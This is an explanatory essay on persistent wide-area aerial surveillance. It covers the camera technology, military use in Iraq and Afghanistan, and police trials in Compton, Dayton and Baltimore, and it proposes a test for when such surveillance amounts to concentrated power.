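# Persistent aerial surveillance, AI search and the concentration of power

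## What wide-area aerial surveillance records, and how to judge the power it gives

Wide-area motion imagery is a method of photographing a whole city from an aircraft, usually once or twice a second, and keeping the pictures so that analysts can follow the people and vehicles in them. It is called persistent surveillance when the aircraft watches one area for hours or days at a time and its operators keep the record. Snyder (2020) recounts in a study of Baltimore that engineers developed the technique for military use during the Iraq war, and that Baltimore police later tried it over their own city. Persistent Surveillance Systems (PSS), a private company in Ohio, flew it for them in 2016 without the public's knowledge, and again from May to October 2020 as the Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) program. In June 2021 a federal appeals court held that the police had violated the Constitution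 by running the program without warrants.

The record covers everyone outdoors in view of the cameras, including people whom nobody suspected of anything at the time. A detective who becomes interested in someone in June can go back to the images from May and see where that person went. This is known as retrospective tracking. It raises a question of privacy, and also a question of whether a small group with such a record and software to search it could gain lasting control over other people, without anyone outside the group being able to check that control. Answering the second question requires some care about what the images contain.

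### From twelve cameras to one map

The HawkEye II, the camera system PSS used in Baltimore, is carried by a single-engine plane that circles the city at between 3,000 and 12,000 feet, below the clouds. It has twelve 16-megapixel cameras, arranged four by three and aimed at slightly different angles so that neighboring views overlap. According to Vision Systems Design's *Multicamera system supports ground reconnaissance*, satellite positioning and inertial sensors supply the plane's location and tilt. An onboard computer uses these to merge the twelve photographs into one, then corrects for lens distortion, camera tilt and uneven ground until the result resembles a view from straight overhead. It then lines the image up with the city's street grid, which gives every pixel a place and a time. This makes it possible to follow people, because a dot at one corner at 2:03:07 must be somewhere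 close by at 2:03:08.

As the plane circles, tall buildings seem to lean one way and then another, an effect called parallax, and software that simply compares two frames will mistake a leaning building for a moving object. *From Video to Knowledge* (2011), from the US weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, describes software that matches successive images pixel by pixel and works out how much of the change comes from the changing viewpoint. This only works if the aircraft keeps circling the same ground, because repeated passes build up a detailed still background against which cars and people stand out.

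The images then travel by radio to ground stations. The Policing Project (2020), a group at New York University's law school that audited the AIR program, found that the onboard computer shrinks each second's images from more than 500 megabytes to about 60, and that analysts have the result within three to five seconds. At that rate, the plane sends 216 gigabytes an hour, or between eight and nine terabytes in a 40-hour week of flying. This roughly matches the ten terabytes a week given in Blue Line's *Eye in sky* (2016), a news report on the earlier flights.

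Storing all the images costs little compared with flying the planes. According to the Fourth Circuit's appeals ruling on the program, *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Baltimore police held 6,683,312 images after the 2020 flights. At 60 megabytes each, they would take up about 400 terabytes, or roughly twenty large hard disks.

### What one pixel covers

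Twelve cameras of 16 megapixels record 192 million pixels, and Digital Trends gave the same total for the finished image in 2016. Each image covered about 32 square miles, or 83 square kilometers. If *A* is the area and *N* the number of pixels, the width of ground under one pixel is

*p* = √(*A* / *N*) = √(83,000,000 m² / 192,000,000) ≈ 0.66 meters.

A person seen from above takes up less than one such square, and so appears as a dot.

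The 0.66-meter pixel width is an average, and probably slightly too optimistic. The cameras' images overlap, so the stitched image has fewer pixels than the cameras record. Vision Systems Design put it at 144 megapixels, which over 32 square miles would mean pixels 0.76 meters wide. The Policing Project gives a much smaller pixel, about 1.45 square feet, but this appears to be a units error, because its own numbers for low-altitude flying (268 million pixels over a square 4.5 miles on a side) work out at 1.45 feet along each edge. The cameras can't record as many as 268 million pixels, so the software has presumably enlarged the image, which adds no detail. The auditors' independent report of 15 to 20 pixels per car fits the 0.66-meter average, since an ordinary car covers about eight square meters, or 19 pixels at that width.

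With so few pixels, an analyst can sometimes make out a car's color, body type or sunroof, and can tell from the direction the car faces whether somebody got out on the driver's side. The analyst can tell almost nothing about a person except whether their clothes are lighter or darker than the pavement. Ross McNutt, the founder of PSS, told the American Civil Liberties Union that the system could not distinguish a person from a bush in a back yard until the person moved.

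With a fixed number of pixels, a camera can cover more ground only by recording less detail. Halving the width of ground each pixel covers quadruples the number of pixels needed for the same area. If the same 192 million pixels were each ten centimeters wide on the ground, they would cover less than two square kilometers. At one centimeter, where the face of someone looking up might be fifteen pixels across, they would cover a square about 140 meters on a side. Covering all 83 square kilometers at that resolution would take some 830 billion pixels every second.

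Cameras have improved. In *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) work with drone images of 12,768 by 9,564 pixels, about 122 million each, and describe a field moving toward sensors with a billion. But even if a billion pixels were spread over Baltimore's 83 square kilometers, each would cover a square 0.29 meters wide, and a person would still appear as a few pixels.

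McNutt told the ACLU that he planned to use better cameras to cover more ground at the same level of detail. Others could choose to capture more detail instead. The contract limited the images to one pixel per person, but The Intercept (2020) reported that the police commissioner, Michael Harrison, said the technology had "the ability to upgrade the quality" if needed. The HawkEye II left only modest room for this, because PSS had programmed its software to keep the image from covering less than three miles by three miles, and at that size a pixel is still about a foot wide.

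### Collecting, tracking, naming, acting

Aerial surveillance has four steps: collecting images, forming tracks from them, identifying the person at the end of a track, and acting on the result. Each step needs different equipment and people, and a rule that restrains one may not affect the others. Much argument about aerial surveillance goes wrong because people treat these steps as a single act.

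Collecting is mostly automatic once the plane is in the air, and it takes in everybody.

A track is a series of dots, linked from one image to the next, that shows the positions of one person or vehicle. In Baltimore, people linked the dots by hand. A tracker clicked on a dot, the image moved forward or back by one second, and the tracker clicked again. The company estimated that tracing an hour of someone's movements took at least two hours. *Vehicle Tracking in Wide Area Motion Imagery* (2017) explains how software can do this in two steps, first detecting whatever has moved against the background, then linking the detections that belong together. Vehicles a few pixels long look too much alike to tell apart, so the program uses only their positions, favoring links that fit how vehicles normally move.

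A person walking in the open moves about two pixels between frames and is easy to follow. A car in traffic at 50 kilometers an hour is harder to follow because it moves 14 meters between frames, about three car lengths, and another car may by then be where it was. Clouds and buildings also break tracks. A track is therefore an inference, and it can jump to the wrong car.

Identifying a person or vehicle in aerial footage depends largely on other sources. The auditors describe a case in which analysts followed a suspect past a shop's camera and noted the time to the second. Detectives watched the shop's footage, ran the face through facial recognition software and made an arrest. License plate readers, which log the plate, place and time of each passing vehicle, help identify cars in the same way. They also help with re-identification, which means matching two separate tracks to one person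 or vehicle. This is needed when a plane lands for the night and the target has to be found again the next day.

Even without cameras on the ground, a track can help identify a person because it often ends at somebody's house. *A System for the Generation of Synthetic Wide Area Aerial Surveillance Imagery* (2018) gives this as a reason why such data is hard to anonymize, and the Fourth Circuit majority made a similar point about people who start and end most days at home. The police offered the one-pixel limit as a protection, but it restricts only what is collected and does very little to prevent people from being identified.

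Acting is the step where somebody decides whether to use force or authority, as when a detective makes an arrest, gets a search warrant or leaves the person alone. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a military design that deliberately keeps this step apart. Software flags a moving object as a possible threat, and an officer then inspects it with a separate zoom camera before deciding what the rules of engagement allow.

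The steps can also happen far apart in time. Images that nobody looked at in the week of the flight can become a track a month later if someone has kept them, so it matters which step a court or legislature regulates. The Fourth Circuit applied its rule to police access to the stored data, which lets the planes fly but requires an officer to get a warrant before opening the record.

### Helicopters, fixed cameras, satellites and phones

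Each older method of police surveillance lacks something that wide-area imagery supplies. A helicopter camera captures far more detail, but it points at one place at a time, as Popular Science's *New Plane-Based Surveillance System Sees Practically Everything* notes of aerial cameras in general. Police therefore have to know beforehand where to point it, and if a shooting happens three streets away, they have no footage to go back to.

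Fixed street cameras often keep a sharp record, but they leave gaps between them. Baltimore's each covered nearly two blocks and could sometimes show a license plate or a face. One person whom PSS tracked passed more than 70 cameras, and without the aerial track an investigator would have had to search the footage from each for the right few seconds. Much of the aerial record's value to police came from showing them which cameras to check and for what times.

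Wide-area aerial surveillance differs from satellite imagery mainly in how long it can watch a place. A satellite in low orbit has a given city in view for only a few minutes at a time, which is enough to count the cars in a parking lot but not to find out where one of them went. *Aerial Vehicle Tracking by Adaptive Fusion of Hyperspectral Likelihood Maps* (2017) states that wide-area imagery has finer resolution than satellites in both space and time, but the spatial advantage did not hold for Baltimore, because the sharpest commercial satellites already offered pixels of about 30 centimeters.

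Phone location data is the closest equivalent to the aerial record, and the Baltimore case was decided on that comparison. Phone companies log where every customer's handset connects, so police can also use this data to look back in time, and the log already has a subscriber's name on it. Logging continues at night and indoors, where the Baltimore planes recorded nothing. But the locations can be imprecise. In the Supreme Court case that the Fourth Circuit relied on, each entry placed the phone somewhere in a wedge of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles, while an aerial track is accurate to about a meter. Phone companies hold their records and police must ask for them, whereas the Baltimore police commissioned the aerial record themselves.

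### A test for concentrated power

Concentrated power here means control over others held by a few people whom no court, electorate, legislature or subordinate can effectively check or remove. A surveillance program can violate privacy while falling far short of this, and Baltimore's may be an example. The four questions below are meant to distinguish the two. A system must do badly on all four to justify the word "control", though a bad answer to one can easily worsen the answer to another.

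1. How few people can run the system? Rulers who need thousands of clerks depend on those clerks, any of whom may refuse, leak or quit. PSS had six analysts in Baltimore in 2016 and 25 to 30 trackers and analysts in 2020. That is a small staff, but the slowness of the work was a restraint in its own right. Thirty people working full time, at two hours of labor for each hour traced, could produce at most 600 hours of tracks a week, or about one hour for every thousand residents. Whoever ran the program had to choose whom to follow. This restraint came from the cost of labor, with no law behind it, and software that forms or searches tracks by itself would remove it.

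2. Who outside the group can refuse or stop it? Outsiders first have to know that the system exists. When the 2016 flights began, the police had not told the mayor, the city council or other elected officials, according to the Associated Press' *Baltimore Police took 1 million surveillance photos of city*, so for some months none of them could have objected. Outsiders also need some way to verify what the operators do, and the authority to make them quit. A limit that the operators set for themselves counts for less, since they can change it.

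3. Does it outlast a change of office-holders? The program and the record can have different answers. Baltimore's last requests for analysis ran until December 8, 2020, the day a mayor who opposed the program took office, and the city ended the contract two months later. An election stopped it. Yet when the judges asked whether it could restart, the city's lawyer replied, "Not under this Mayor," and the majority observed that no legal barrier bound the next one. The images proved more durable than the people who ordered them: in November 2020 PSS still had everything from the 2016 flights, though the city had changed police commissioners several times since. The worst case would be a record that helps incumbents stay in office, for instance by showing them whom a reporter or a rival candidate has been meeting.

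4. Can those who know also act? Knowing where someone spent the afternoon gives little control to a person who cannot arrest, dismiss, blackmail or attack them. In Baltimore the analysts worked for a company and the power of arrest belonged to the police, so a serious abuse would usually have needed someone on each side to go along with it. That is a thin safeguard when one side is the other's paying customer, but it is still a safeguard. Military drones show how completely it can disappear. The aircraft that Livermore's engineers had in mind in 2011 carried the cameras and, often, the missiles as well.

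## 2006–2014: military systems over Iraq and Afghanistan

Wide-area motion imagery began as a way to watch nuclear sites for signs of proliferation. In 2003 engineers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built an airborne camera with 4 million pixels, and their project, Sonoma, went on to develop such cameras. The Defense Department took over the camera work in 2005 for a more urgent purpose, countering insurgents' homemade roadside bombs, which had become the biggest killer of American troops in Iraq.

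Someone can bury a bomb in a few minutes and be gone hours before a convoy drives over it. Drones already carried video cameras, but each showed only a small patch of ground, which troops compared to looking through a soda straw. These cameras missed the digging unless an operator happened to be pointing one at the right stretch of road. A wide-area camera would record the digging without an operator having to choose that stretch.

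### The systems

The Army sent the first system, Constant Hawk, to Iraq in the summer of 2006 on Shorts 360s, small twin-engine transport planes. A later version flew over Afghanistan on King Air 350s with a 96-megapixel camera, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Walking Back the Cat*. Systems of this generation took about two pictures a second. At half a meter of ground per pixel, 96 million pixels would cover 24 square kilometers, about the area of a fair-sized town.

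Private companies did much of the work. Under a 2009 contract, L-3 Communications was to own the Afghan planes and the ground station and employ the pilots and intelligence analysts. In Iraq another contractor, Jorge Scientific, flew the planes, analyzed the images and kept the archive. In 2011 the Army expected to pay $18.9 million to keep four planes operating in Afghanistan for three months, or about $1.6 million per plane per month.

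The Air Force Research Laboratory and Los Alamos National Laboratory developed Angel Fire for the Marines, and it reached Iraq in 2007. Its main difference from the Army's Constant Hawk was that it sent pictures straight to units on the ground. Doyle's *Spy tech caught in battle* (2007) describes a marine looking over the streets he is about to patrol and replaying anything suspicious. The Army liked the idea but worried that relying on the Air Force would mean losing control of its own drones. StrategyPage's *Constant Hawk Versus Angel Fire Deathmatch* (2007) puts that year's funding at $84 million for Constant Hawk and $55 million for Angel Fire.

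The Air Force's Gorgon Stare followed in 2011. Mounted on the Reaper, an armed drone, its five daylight and four infrared cameras covered about 16 square kilometers at two frames a second. The full image was too large to transmit live. According to *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), by the nonprofit research institute RAND, the drone instead sent ten or more small windows cut from the image, each roughly equal to one ordinary drone video.

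Also in 2011, the Army began hanging a system named Kestrel from tethered balloons above its bases in Afghanistan. Its six cameras covered every direction, and it could store 30 days of images. The first four units had no infrared cameras, so they could not record at night. By mid-2012 the Army had replaced them with ten units that worked day and night.

The most powerful camera of the period was ARGUS-IS, which BAE Systems built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It combined 368 five-megapixel phone cameras behind four telescopes, giving 1.8 billion pixels over 100 square kilometers. That works out to 0.24 meters of ground per pixel, compared with 0.66 in Baltimore. Livermore gives its speed as 12 frames a second, though RAND found estimates between 5 and 15. At 12 frames a second, a car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour moves about 1.2 meters between pictures, compared with 14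 in Baltimore, so software is much less likely to confuse it with the car behind. The Air Force built ARGUS-IS into a second version of Gorgon Stare, which entered service in 2014.

### From an explosion back to a house

Suppose a plane has been circling since 6:00 in the morning when a bomb goes off under a truck at 9:40. An analyst can mark the spot and call up images of it from any moment back to 6:00.

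The analyst next has to find out when the bomb was planted. The recording holds 26,400 pictures, taken at two a second. If the digging left a mark that the camera can see, the analyst can check the picture from 7:50, halfway through, for disturbed earth. That rules out half the recording, and repeating the check on the remaining half each time will find the moment in about 15 steps. But a patch of loose soil may well be smaller than a pixel, and then the analyst has to play the recording and look for something larger, such as a car that stopped at 7:12 and drove off at 7:16.

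The analyst then follows that car backward from 7:12, picture by picture, to where it set out, and forward from 7:16 to where it went. If both tracks end at the same walled house, the record can also show which other vehicles stopped there that morning and where they came from. With this information, a commander can raid the house or watch it for a few days to see who else turns up.

Tracing a bomber's car back to a house can fail in several ways. The bomber may have come at night, before the plane arrived or when its cameras could not see. The car may have passed under trees, or the driver may have switched cars inside a garage. Even an unbroken track shows only where a car stopped, and the house may belong to a cousin who knew nothing about the bomb.

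### Did the systems reduce bombings?

Defense Industry Daily reports that the military did use this method to catch people who had planted bombs. Colonel Mark Koch commanded the Angel Fire unit in Iraq's Anbar province for seven months of 2008. In an Air Force news story, *Angel Fire surveillance a key tactical asset* (Zachary, 2009), he recalls that the unit flew more than 600 missions with four aircraft, watched "several" bombs explode, and helped the Marines determine where they came from. So the tracing probably worked some of the time, though "several" is a small number for more than 600 missions.

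The military news site StrategyPage has made much larger claims for Constant Hawk. Its *Constant Hawk Delivers* (2007) called the system very successful and mentioned that the Army had named it one of its ten best inventions of 2006. The site's *Son Of Hawk Sees More* (2020) credited the system with largely ending bomb attacks on supply convoys in Iraq. It also said that Constant Hawk "and several other efforts" grew into a campaign that killed more than 3,000 people caught setting up bombs or ambushes.

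There is very little evidence for these claims. None of the accounts compares the number of bombs before and after the planes arrived, or on roads with and without coverage. This is a serious gap, because attacks across Iraq fell steeply from the second half of 2007, after the United States had sent more troops and many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda. A drop on the roads that Constant Hawk covered would be evidence for the system only if it was larger than the drop elsewhere. The 2006 award doesn't support the claims either, since the Army gave it to a system that had been in Iraq for only a few months of that year.

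It's also unclear how much finding the right person helps. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, a critical account of drone warfare, cites studies by Rex Rivolo of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon. Rivolo found that in Afghanistan and Colombia, killing the intended target could make an armed network more dangerous, because the group splintered or crueler leaders took over. This applies more to a commander living in the house than to the driver of the car, but the purpose of tracing a bomb was usually to find the people behind the driver.

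### What the Air Force's testers found

The best official evidence on Gorgon Stare concerns whether the equipment worked. The Air Force's 53rd Wing tested it in Florida in late 2010, and a draft of its findings, dated December 30, leaked a few weeks later. McLeary (2011), in *"DO NOT" Field Gorgon Stare, USAF Evaluation Says*, reports that in the first seven flights, totaling 64 hours, the camera's aim wandered so badly that the images were unusable. The wing flew 20 more times, for another 234 hours, and still recommended against sending the system to war.

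Winslow Wheeler, a former defense budget expert in Congress, went through the memo for *Gorgon Stare Blinks A Lot; Testers Say Don't Field Til Fixed* (2011) and counted 13 serious deficiencies. By day, the live images were good enough to follow vehicles but not people. At night they were barely good enough for vehicles. A black triangle drifted across the picture where the cameras' views failed to meet, and the images sometimes stopped for minutes, which would break any track. Images also reached one type of ground station 12 to 18 seconds late, in which time a car going 50 kilometers an hour travels 170 to 250 meters. A random software error put the map grid in the wrong place, so a correctly identified house could come with the wrong coordinates.

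The worst problem for tracing bombs may have been the delay in getting the sharper images. These stayed on the aircraft until it landed, and the testers found that downloading them took too long for "timely forensic analysis".

Days after the date on the memo, Major General James Poss, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, told the Washington Post that with Gorgon Stare "we can see everything". After the memo leaked, the Air Force's development office complained that the testers had gone beyond the system's specifications, and that the designers had expected flat country with more vehicles. Wheeler pointed out that these assumptions ruled out Afghanistan, where the Air Force was about to send the system. According to FlightGlobal, David Deptula, a retired general who had run Air Force intelligence until the previous August, blamed the testing process and human error.

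A spokesman, Johnson (2011), replied that the service had since revised the draft. The new version listed three issues, all with fixes in place: technical instructions, the images and map coordinates at the ground station, and compatibility with the troops' video terminals. Johnson did not mention the trouble following people on foot.

The first version went to Afghanistan that spring and had flown about 10,000 hours by July 2014, with a reported availability of 95 percent. One tester had earlier put availability at 55 to 65 percent, so if the later figure is right, the Air Force had fixed the reliability problems. Availability measures only whether the equipment was ready for use, though, and the Air Force's later assessment of its usefulness was lukewarm. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorgon Stare, Sentinel, and MQ-X*, Colonel Brandon Baker says Gorgon Stare "solved a unique problem"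 in Afghanistan but may not suit the service's broader needs.

### Too much video, too few analysts

Even with perfect cameras, the Air Force would not have had enough people to watch the video. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded 24 years' worth of video in 2009, according to an article cited in the ACLU's *Report Details Government's Ability to Analyze Massive Aerial Surveillance Video Streams*. That is about 210,000 hours. Someone working full time can watch perhaps 2,000 hours a year, so watching all of it once would have taken a little over a hundred people a year.

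The Air Force needed many more than that because it watched the video live, in teams. RAND reports that the official crew for a single video feed was seven people. Covering every hour of the week, allowing for leave and illness, took 30 analysts per patrol.

Wide-area cameras multiplied the number of feeds. ARGUS-IS could supply 65 windows at once, which would take 1,950 people at 30 analysts per window. General James Cartwright, the second-ranking officer in the US military, presumably used this calculation when he said that a single drone with the next generation of sensors would require 2,000 analysts (The Washington Times, 2010). RAND did the same calculation for the whole fleet planned for 2015, with 3,900 windows, and got 117,000 analysts, a third of the active-duty Air Force. In October 2013, a senior Air Force official was still citing a need for more than 100,000, against about 6,000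 on hand (*Focusing ISR*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

RAND itself described the 117,000 figure as fictitious. Many sites already used crews half the official size, and the calculation assumed that somebody had to watch every window all the time. Giving each analyst more screens would not have been a good solution. RAND cited British experiments from the early 1970s in which volunteers watched staged footage of a prison and pressed a button when they saw something suspicious. They caught every incident with one screen, 83 to 84 percent with four or nine, and 64 percent or less with sixteen.

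The shortage was much less severe for the original purpose of tracing bombs, because nobody had to watch the recording until something exploded, and then one analyst followed one car. Preventing attacks by spotting the digging as it happened required people to watch every road. An organization that only investigates afterward can therefore cover a city with a small staff, as the Baltimore police later did.

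### Persistics

Livermore developed its Persistics software to narrow the gap between the amount of video and the number of analysts available to watch it. It first had to make the recordings small enough to send and store. The software corrects for the aircraft's changing viewpoint, after which nearly everything in a picture matches the previous one, so it needs to keep full detail only for what moves. Livermore says this shrinks the data about 1,000 times, compared with ten times for still-image compression and at most 30 for ordinary video compression. ARGUS-IS recorded some 1.3 trillion pixels a minute, which is at least 1.3 terabytes. Compressed 1,000 times, that would be roughly a gigabyte, less than the Baltimore plane sent down each minute from a camera with about a tenth as many pixels.

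Persistics also tracked thousands of moving objects at once, automatically, and let analysts search the tracks. They could request every vehicle that had stopped at a certain address that day, or every frame that showed a particular car between one and two o'clock. In the bomb example, this would replace much of the work of finding out who else had visited the house. The laboratory was also working on software to flag behavior that departed from "normal social and cultural patterns". That software worried the ACLU, which had no great objection to such tools on foreign battlefields but noted that Livermore was already proposing them for American borders and ports.

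It is hard to say how well the tracking worked. Livermore tested the compression on real Constant Hawk images, but its 2011 account gives no error rate for the tracks and acknowledges that glinting sunlight could produce false ones. In 2012, RAND concluded that automatic recognition was not ready to replace analysts. Its follow-up study, *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (Cordova, Millard and colleagues, 2013), recommended using software to direct analysts to the frames that mattered. It also called for standard tests on footage with known correct answers, which suggests that the Air Force still had no common way to measure how often such programs followed the wrong car.

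## 2012–2019: trials over cities

Ross McNutt developed Angel Fire in the early 2000s with a team of Air Force engineering students. After retiring, he founded PSS to sell the same kind of surveillance to police. The Outline's *Why some Baltimore residents are lobbying to bring back aerial surveillance* dates the company's first police flights to 2007. WSWS (2014), a socialist news site, quoted the PSS website as claiming that the company had worked with police in Philadelphia, Baltimore and Dayton, the Los Angeles County sheriff, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the border authorities. As of 2018, however, no city had signed a long-term contract. The company relied on short trials, which police departments could often accept without outside approval.

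Analysts can easily misread such images. On an early flight for the Border Patrol in the mid-2000s, they saw a long single file of figures in the desert, took them for drug smugglers and sent agents to intercept them, but the agents found cattle. The Rumpus' *Under Surveillance* (2026), a review of Snyder's later book about Baltimore, retells the story.

### Ciudad Juárez

McNutt's most persuasive material came from Ciudad Juárez, a Mexican border city where PSS flew to track drug gangs. Dayton Daily News' *Wide net, big problems cast by new police tools* describes him showing footage from there to retirees in Ohio. Small dots move about the streets, then one stops for good and the others scatter. McNutt told the audience that this was the second murder in the first hour of the first full day of flying, and that PSS had witnessed 34 in total. In *Aerial Surveillance Presentation*, a set of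 emails to Baltimore officials, McNutt (2019) gave a career total of 39 murders witnessed, which fits 34 in Juárez and five in Baltimore. He also claimed confessions to 75 murders, presumably because arrested gunmen admitted to other killings.

All these figures come from McNutt. PSS's website described its foreign clients only as "a number of international customers", so it is hard to establish who in Mexico hired the company, what they paid or what they told residents. The company kept its images of Juárez as training material, including those of people who happened to be outdoors that day. When Snyder trained at its headquarters years later, he practiced on these images, and the tracks he photographed there included the cars of three suspects in the assassination of a police officer.

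### Compton

In September 2011 PSS offered to let the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department test the HawkEye II. The department chose Compton, a city of about ten square miles, because it was flat and its tall courthouse gave the radio link a clear path. The Center for Investigative Reporting story that made the test public in 2014, quoted by WitnessLA, gave another reason, that deputies had noticed a burst of necklace snatchings. Both reasons may have influenced the choice.

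The plane flew over Compton for six daylight hours a day from January 9 to 17, 2012, recording at most 54 hours. PSS supplied the aircraft, and the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department mentioned no payment in its later account, *Airborne Surveillance System Tested in 2012 in the City of Compton* (2014). The department did not tell residents about the flights. "We kept it pretty hush-hush," an official said afterward. Shen (2016) repeated the remark in *As in Baltimore, police did aerial surveillance in Compton secretly* when the Baltimore flights came to light.

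The sheriff's evaluators decided that the system was of no use to them. The images were black and white and did not show anyone's age, sex or race, and the evaluators struggled to tell a subcompact car from a full-sized SUV. That is about what one would expect, since at Baltimore's 0.66 meters per pixel, a four-meter car is six pixels long and a large SUV eight.

The department also cited the poor image quality to explain why it had not told the public, arguing that the images could not compromise anyone's identity. This is a bad argument because PSS identifies people by following them to a ground camera or a house, and Compton had cameras in a shopping center and in its parks. The department did not describe any attempt to combine the aerial images with footage from those cameras. So the test is probably weak evidence of whether the method could have caught the necklace thieves or whether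 it threatened anyone's privacy.

The public didn't learn of the Compton flights for more than two years, so public opposition played no part in ending them. The department says it kept none of the footage. The Los Angeles Times' *Sheriff ran air surveillance over Compton without telling residents* (2014) reported a proposal, made after the disclosure, to require authorities to notify residents before installing monitoring equipment.

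### Dayton

In June 2012, police in Dayton, Ohio, near PSS's offices, tested the system for eight days over a community college. Activists later obtained the department's slides, which the ACLU's *Ohio Aerial Surveillance System Moving Forward* describes. Officers chose 18 incidents to follow. In one, analysts tracked a robbery suspect to three businesses and to the gas station where the suspect had stopped beforehand. The slides call this a "test operation", and the ACLU could not tell whether the police had staged the crimes.

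The department then wanted to buy 120 hours of flying. The ACLU of Ohio reported the price as $1,000 an hour. Unlike a free trial, a $120,000 contract had to go before the elected City Commission, which gave opponents a date to prepare for. A group of residents met the police with the ACLU's help and asked for changes to the draft policy. The police made a few small ones, but the policy still did not require a warrant, set clear limits on keeping or sharing the images, or provide for independent oversight.

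The commission never voted on the contract. After community meetings, the city manager, Tim Riordan, announced in April 2013 that he would not bring it forward, according to WYSO's *Dayton Rejects Controversial Aerial Surveillance Plan* (2013). He still saw benefits in the technology but had heard "enough confusion over how it would be applied to concern us". Dayton Daily News reported that Commissioner Nan Whaley thought the plan put technology ahead of civil liberties, while Commissioner Joey Williams supported the withdrawal but wanted the city to come back to the idea. The police chief, Richard Biehl, was still arguing for aerial surveillance the next year, mainly as a deterrent, in an interview that Common Dreams (2014) discussed.

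### Baltimore: who decided and who paid

In April 2015 Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died of a spinal injury suffered in Baltimore police custody. Unrest followed, and by the end of the year the city had record numbers of homicides. *Big Brother's Bigger Brother* (Snyder 2020) traces the flights to conversations late that year between PSS and the head of the police department's street-camera program, who agreed to a 90-day trial.

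The trial cost $360,000 by McNutt's account, or about $1,150 per flight hour, which is close to the price Dayton had turned down. Laura and John Arnold, Texas philanthropists whose fortune came from John Arnold's hedge fund, paid for it. The Police Foundation, a research group in Washington, helped arrange the gift and in return got to review the program. The money passed through the Baltimore Community Foundation, whose president said he knew nothing about it, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2016). It had been held in a fund for the police that the foundation sponsored, according to a later correction in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Nonprofit Quarterly had described a donor-advised fund, in which donors recommend where a charity sends their money.

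Because of the Arnolds' gift, the police did not need city money or a budget vote, so the council never got the kind of advance notice that stopped the plan in Dayton. The Arnolds said afterward that they had taken no position on whether Baltimore should use the system. They may well have seen the gift as paying for an experiment, but it also meant that elected officials did not have to take a position on the system.

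### Who knew

The police kept the flights secret from the city's public defenders as well as its elected officials. Kelly Swanston, a public defender, wrote that the police had used the images to charge her office's clients without disclosing where the evidence came from, and that innocent clients had lost the chance to subpoena footage that might have cleared them (quoted in Stanley 2016, *Baltimore Aerial Surveillance Program Retained Data Despite 45-Day Privacy Policy Limit*). But McNutt wrote that the major crimes division of the State's Attorney's office reviewed and approved the program in 2016.

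Accounts differ on whether the police meant to keep the flights secret. The police said they had regarded the plane as an extension of their street cameras, and the Police Foundation's reviewers "found no evidence to contradict" this. But according to Snyder, internal emails indicate that McNutt opposed the secrecy and that police officials insisted on it. "We were not allowed to say what we were doing," McNutt told The Outline. The emails deserve more weight than the review, because the foundation called its review limited and had helped to fund the program.

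### What the plane recorded and what it solved

The Associated Press reported that police logs list about 100 flights totaling 314 hours, in January and February and from June to August. At one picture a second, that is about 1.1 million pictures, consistent with the police figure of more than a million. The plane could photograph up to a third of the city at a time. It was in the air for about 6 percent of the hours between its first flight, on January 13, and its last, on August 7.

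That was still more than six analysts could handle. McNutt wrote that about 250 emergency calls came in from the area during each flight, and that on some days the images contained two or three shootings and the analysts "could not keep up".

According to Baltimore Fishbowl's summary of the Police Foundation's count, police used images from the summer flights in briefings on 105 cases, including five homicides and 15 shootings. But 58 of the cases were traffic accidents and hit-and-runs, and four were complaints about dirt bikes. McNutt had assured the ACLU that police would use the system only for major crimes, and he told The Outline that the trial had concentrated on offenses such as murder, robbery and rape. No rule limited the police to major crimes, so they evidently used the system for whatever it did well, including traffic accidents, where they identified the responsible driver in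 35 of 42 cases.

The results for violent crime are much harder to judge. The foundation credited the images with advancing ten murder or shooting investigations, which does not mean the cases were solved. The department kept poor records, and the Pulitzer Center cites a later Baltimore Sun finding that the footage may have helped close one of the roughly 100 murders during the period.

The best-documented success is the investigation of an assault on a police officer. Analysts followed two suspects for over two hours, past 75 street cameras, and detectives got 28 usable pictures of them, some showing them getting on a bike before the attack and off it afterward. Both pleaded guilty, the second in August 2019 after the trial had been postponed nine times.

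*A review of the Baltimore Police Department’s use of persistent surveillance* (2017), which the National Policing Institute published under an earlier name, concluded that the method had the potential to clear more crimes at lower cost, and that police elsewhere should wait for a more rigorous evaluation. That seems about right, although the first conclusion depends heavily on the word "potential".

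### What disclosure stopped

Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the program on August 23, 2016, in an article by Monte Reel, with whom McNutt had agreed to cooperate. According to police logs, the plane had not flown for two weeks by then. In October the police commissioner, Kevin Davis, defended the trial and announced more flights, for Fleet Week and the Baltimore Marathon. But the city council was planning a hearing and state legislators were considering limits on police surveillance, and by January 2017 the program was no longer operating. Disclosure kept the trial from quietly becoming routine, and the plane did not return on a regular basis for more than three years.

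The police had said online that they kept images for 45 days unless an investigation or prosecution needed them. On September 20, however, Davis wrote to the public defenders that PSS had saved every image from the trial. On August 26 the defenders had asked the police to preserve footage, which would justify keeping images recorded after about July 12. Under the 45-day policy, images from the winter and June should already have been deleted, except those tied to cases.

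The defenders had good reason to want the images saved. McNutt told residents about a man whom an officer had accused of dealing drugs from his house. A search found no drugs but did find an old unregistered shotgun, which could have meant life in prison for someone with his record. At the public defender's request, PSS reviewed several hours of images and found that only two cars had visited the house. McNutt said the case ended the next day. That evidence might have been destroyed under a strict 45-day limit. However, police could also search any images kept long enough to help defendants.

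The Baltimore Sun reported that PSS was also considering selling its data to insurance companies, and Stanley pointed out that insurers could use it to learn who speeds and who goes to bars. The Outline states that PSS did sell them traffic data, but this is less certain because the article credits the wrong newspaper with uncovering the program.

### The campaign to bring it back

After the scandal, sympathetic people in city government advised McNutt to seek support among Black residents. By August 2019 he had held 59 community meetings. Two West Baltimore residents, Joyous Jones and Archie Williams, came to an early meeting as skeptics and later founded a group, Community With Solutions, to lobby for the plane's return.

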